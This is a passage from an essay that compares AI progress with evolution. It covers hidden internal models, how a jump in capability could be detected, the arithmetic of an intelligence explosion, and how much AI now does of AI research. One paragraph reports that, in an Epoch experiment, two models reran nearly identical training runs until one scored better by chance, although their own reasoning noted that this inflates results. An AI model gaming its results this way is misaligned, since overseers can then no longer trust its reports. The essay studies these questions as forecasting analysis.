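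The results are compatible with gradual progress, but that doesn't show that progress was gradual. To find out whether they broke a trend, we would need scores from before and after them on a fixed set of problems that range from easy to very hard. The number of years a problem has been open is a poor substitute, because some old problems are merely neglected. Counting solved problems is also unreliable, because companies can try far more problems as their systems get cheaper, and they announce successes more readily than failures.

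### Models that outsiders haven't seen

Public releases are samples from a longer series of models, much as fossils are samples from a lineage. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones. Anthropic concedes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that the world can't see what happens inside AI companies.

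Forecasters should soon be able to tell a delayed release from a jump in progress. If a company releases nothing for a year and then releases a model that falls on the old trend line, the record will have a plateau and a step, but the new model won't be ahead of the trend. Forecasters can check this because they know when each model came out, whereas palaeontologists may have to guess how much time is missing from a rock sequence.

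Holding back only the best models is more misleading. Suppose a company's internal models improve by 15 points a year, but for two years it releases weaker ones that improve by only 5. Its best internal model is then 20 points ahead of its best public one. If the company releases that internal model, outsiders will see a jump worth four years of progress at the recent public rate, although the developers saw none. Outsiders could also miss a real jump if a company followed it by releasing a series of cheaper and weaker versions, because the public record would look smooth.

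METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR estimates that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3 times (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026).

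Although the published graph includes some unreleased models, it can't show whether progress was gradual. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it in several ways. METR argues that a jump alone doesn't explain the data, but also fits a substantial jump when the model Claude Mythos appeared, followed by a rise in the slope to about 1.6 times its earlier value. dprkay adds that the margins of error are large enough for the pattern to be noise. Palaeontologists have the same trouble telling a burst from a random walk with only a few samples.

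Secrecy may also make progress itself more uneven. In the programming contests that Yin and Wang studied, contestants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the best solutions so far. When solutions stayed hidden, record holders went on setting records at a nearly constant rate, while everyone else's chances of setting one fell steeply. Yin and Wang expect something similar in AI, where a company with the best model can refine it step by step, but rivals who can't see how it works have to rely more on rare leaps.

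### What a real discontinuity would look like

A convincing test would measure a developer's best models every few weeks, including unreleased ones. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, the horizons of two models released six months apart should differ about threefold even without a jump. Over two weeks, the expected gain is about 9 per cent, so a doubling in that time would be hard to explain as ordinary progress. The margin of error would also have to be much smaller than a doubling, which requires longer and harder tasks than METR had in mid-2026.

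The scores should show partial progress. Reliability on each step of a task is therefore a better measure than the share of whole tasks completed, and a range of mathematical problems is better than one famous conjecture. Researchers should choose the tests and extend the earlier trend before they see the new model's results, so that they can't pick the comparison that makes the jump look largest or smallest. They should also track both pretraining loss and performance on real work. A sudden drop in loss with no increase in computing would point to a better way of learning from text. A jump in performance with no change in loss, as with o1, would point to the later stages of training.

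Even a clear jump in the scores could come from one change or from many. A new model usually combines many changes, and one of them may account for most of the gain, just as two neighbouring species may differ by one large mutation or by hundreds of small ones. Developers could find out by retraining the old model with the same data and computing power and adding the changes one at a time. A single change that accounted for most of the gain would be the closest thing in AI to the large mutation that saltationists had in mind. If the gain came from dozens of changes that the company had tested separately over the previous year, the company would have made the progress gradually and released it all at once.

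## Could gradual steps still bring a very fast takeoff?

A company that improves its models only through small, tested changes could still progress extremely fast if the models found the changes. Better models would find the next improvements sooner, and those would make the models better still. Forecasters call the extreme version of this an intelligence explosion, and it doesn't require any single step to be large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) divides the process into two parts: AI systems add to the AI research workforce, and the larger workforce then builds better systems, which enlarge it further. Biology offers little guidance on how fast this could go, because evolution has very little ability to improve itself.

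### Weak parallels in biology

Sexual reproduction is one case where evolution changed how it searches. In an asexual population, two helpful mutations that arise in different individuals compete, and a lineage can have both only if one arises again in a carrier of the other. Sex can combine them within a few generations. But an animal that evolves better eyes does not become better at recombining genes, so the gain in speed doesn't build on itself.

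Mutation rates also evolve. In several of Lenski's twelve populations of bacteria, a mutation damaged the machinery that corrects copying errors and made further mutations far more common, in some cases around a hundredfold. The damaged gene spreads by luck, when it causes a helpful mutation in the same cell and is inherited along with it. It also causes many harmful mutations, and the helpful ones still arise at random. Those populations adapted only slightly faster than the others.

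Culture is the closest analogy because it does speed itself up. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites writing, printing and digital networks as ways to preserve and share knowledge, so that more people can work in parallel and each has less to repeat. But books didn't redesign their readers' brains, and every new researcher still needs about two decades to grow up and learn.

AI could greatly shorten this loop. Developers can use a better training method in the very next model. That model can start work as soon as its training ends, in as many copies as the company's computers can run. Developers can also choose a change because it will speed up research, whereas natural selection favours a higher mutation rate only by accident.

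### When each doubling comes sooner

A simple model shows when the loop would speed up. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and software capability is how much research the AI can do on them. Let r be the number of times capability doubles each time total research to date doubles.

To double capability, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but the AI now works twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the one before, is

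2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes a year, the results are:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 3 months | 3.3 years |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 years | 1,023 years |

Ten doublings make the AI about a thousand times as capable. With r at 2, all later doublings would in theory fit into the next six weeks. Some physical limit would stop this before the six weeks were over, but the curve has no jump in it, since each doubling always takes 71 per cent as long as the last. The takeoff is sudden only in that many small changes happen quickly. Unlike Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees, this scenario doesn't require any small change to have a large effect.

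A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten compares gradual but very fast progress to the face of Mount Everest, where points a millimetre apart are at almost the same height but nobody would want to ski down. The review discusses a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, whose model contains no sudden breakthrough. He expected AI to take about three years to go from being able to do 20 per cent of jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and to become clearly superhuman within another year.

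### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing growth rates. If research effort and software efficiency both double every year, r is 1. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that the computing needed for a given task falls about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. That gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli compares this with earlier estimates, and the last column here applies the formula above to each of them:

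| Basis of the estimate | r | Range | Time for each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 1.15 |
| Language models (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 0.96 |
| Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 0.89 |
| Computer vision (another study) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 0.87 |
| Language models (another study) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 0.72 |

Most of the ranges include values on both sides of 1, so we can't tell from the data whether progress would speed up or slow down. A value just above 1 would also speed progress up much less than the word "explosion" suggests. At 1.07, the first ten doublings would take a little over eight years instead of ten.

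AI can't yet do all the research, and Tadepalli's main contribution is to separate two things that have to improve. AI has to become able to do a growing share of research tasks, or people doing the rest will hold back progress. It also has to do each task with less computing, or a fixed stock of computers will have to cover more and more tasks. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values, and in 49 per cent of them both kinds of progress were fast enough for an explosion, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest.

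The share of tasks automated seemed to grow fast enough in most simulations, but that result depends on METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it, and infers the spread of task lengths from 96 of METR's tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. In real research, length alone probably doesn't determine which tasks a model can do.

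### Waiting for experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing that researchers need for experiments, which may be the most important limit. An AI can quickly propose many training methods, but finding out which ones work still requires training networks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to work other than the final training of its products.

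How much this matters depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes for simplicity that the two are equally important, so that the rate of progress in methods rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Researchers who work nine times as fast then improve methods only three times as fast. If the computing for experiments stays fixed, the model above changes to

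2^(1/r − 1/2)

and doublings come sooner only if r is above 2. None of the central estimates in the table is that high.

This is a strong objection to an explosion driven by software alone, but it isn't decisive. Better software can also reduce the computing each experiment needs, and if that fell as fast as AI's research ability grew, the original formula would apply again. AI might also choose its experiments better. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well researchers' work can replace experimental computing was inconclusive.

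They also describe how progress could accelerate only temporarily. Suppose training has two stages that each use half of the computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that stage came to need no computing, training would be only twice as efficient overall. Progress would speed up for a while and then be limited by the stage AI couldn't improve. A shortage of data could have a similar effect.

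By their own rough calculation, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or computing power. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. Two of them write in a note for METR (2026) that none of the evidence for these limits is overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

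### How much AI research AI does now

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace suggests that the loop is already having some effect. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. The difference may be because earlier scores understated how good Anthropic's models were, which would exaggerate their later gains.

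An acceleration can also have other causes. Epoch AI links the earlier one, in April 2024, to the rise of models that reason before answering. A doubled pace also may not sustain itself. Cotra notes that as researchers use up the easier ideas, AI has to help them more and more just to keep progress at its new rate. She estimates that Anthropic's researchers may now need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI, close to the twelvefold speed-up its staff informally report.

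Direct tests of AI as a researcher have produced less impressive results. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an experiment in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique. Each had 3,000 hours on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 per cent after allowing for how much it slowed training. Claude Fable 5's technique produced no real gain.

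Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, although their reasoning included the point that this would inflate the results. Someone would therefore have to check their work carefully, which would use up some of the time saved. Newer models that had probably memorised the human method still failed to match it fully, so coming up with the idea was not the only difficulty.

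Kirgis and colleagues tried a different test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They gave AI agents six days, thousands of dollars' worth of computing and the central questions of two unpublished papers, then asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

These results are compatible with METR's. The two experiments covered three research problems between them and used publicly available models, while Anthropic's staff also have stronger internal ones. More importantly, AI can speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone, if people choose the questions and AI does most of the engineering. But if people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, research can't go more than ten times as fast.

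Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run more efficiently, and less with designing new architectures. If so, AI's main effect for now is to speed up small refinements. Progress could then be rapid while still coming in small steps.

### What forecasters expect

Forecasters disagree about where this leads. Cotra calculates by naive extrapolation that AI would reach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of humans, within a year if the recent acceleration keeps compounding. Mowshowitz notes that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, although Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. He also notes that Ryan Greenblatt, another forecaster, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 15 to 30 per cent this year.

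Mowshowitz also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does. On that basis, Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. In his 2023 forecast, Davidson gave more weight to a slow takeoff. Assuming no sudden jumps in progress, he gave about a 15 per cent chance that AI would go from being able to do 20 per cent of cognitive work to all of it in under a year, and about a 40 per cent chance that this would take more than five years.

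The biologists' case against saltation gives some reason to expect each improvement to be small, at least when developers start from a design that already works well. But it doesn't limit how quickly improvements can follow one another. In Nilsson and Pelger's model, an eye evolved through 1,829 steps of 1 per cent over about 364,000 generations. If AI systems found ten improvements of that size every day, they would make as many in six months. Nobody knows whether that many improvements remain to be found.
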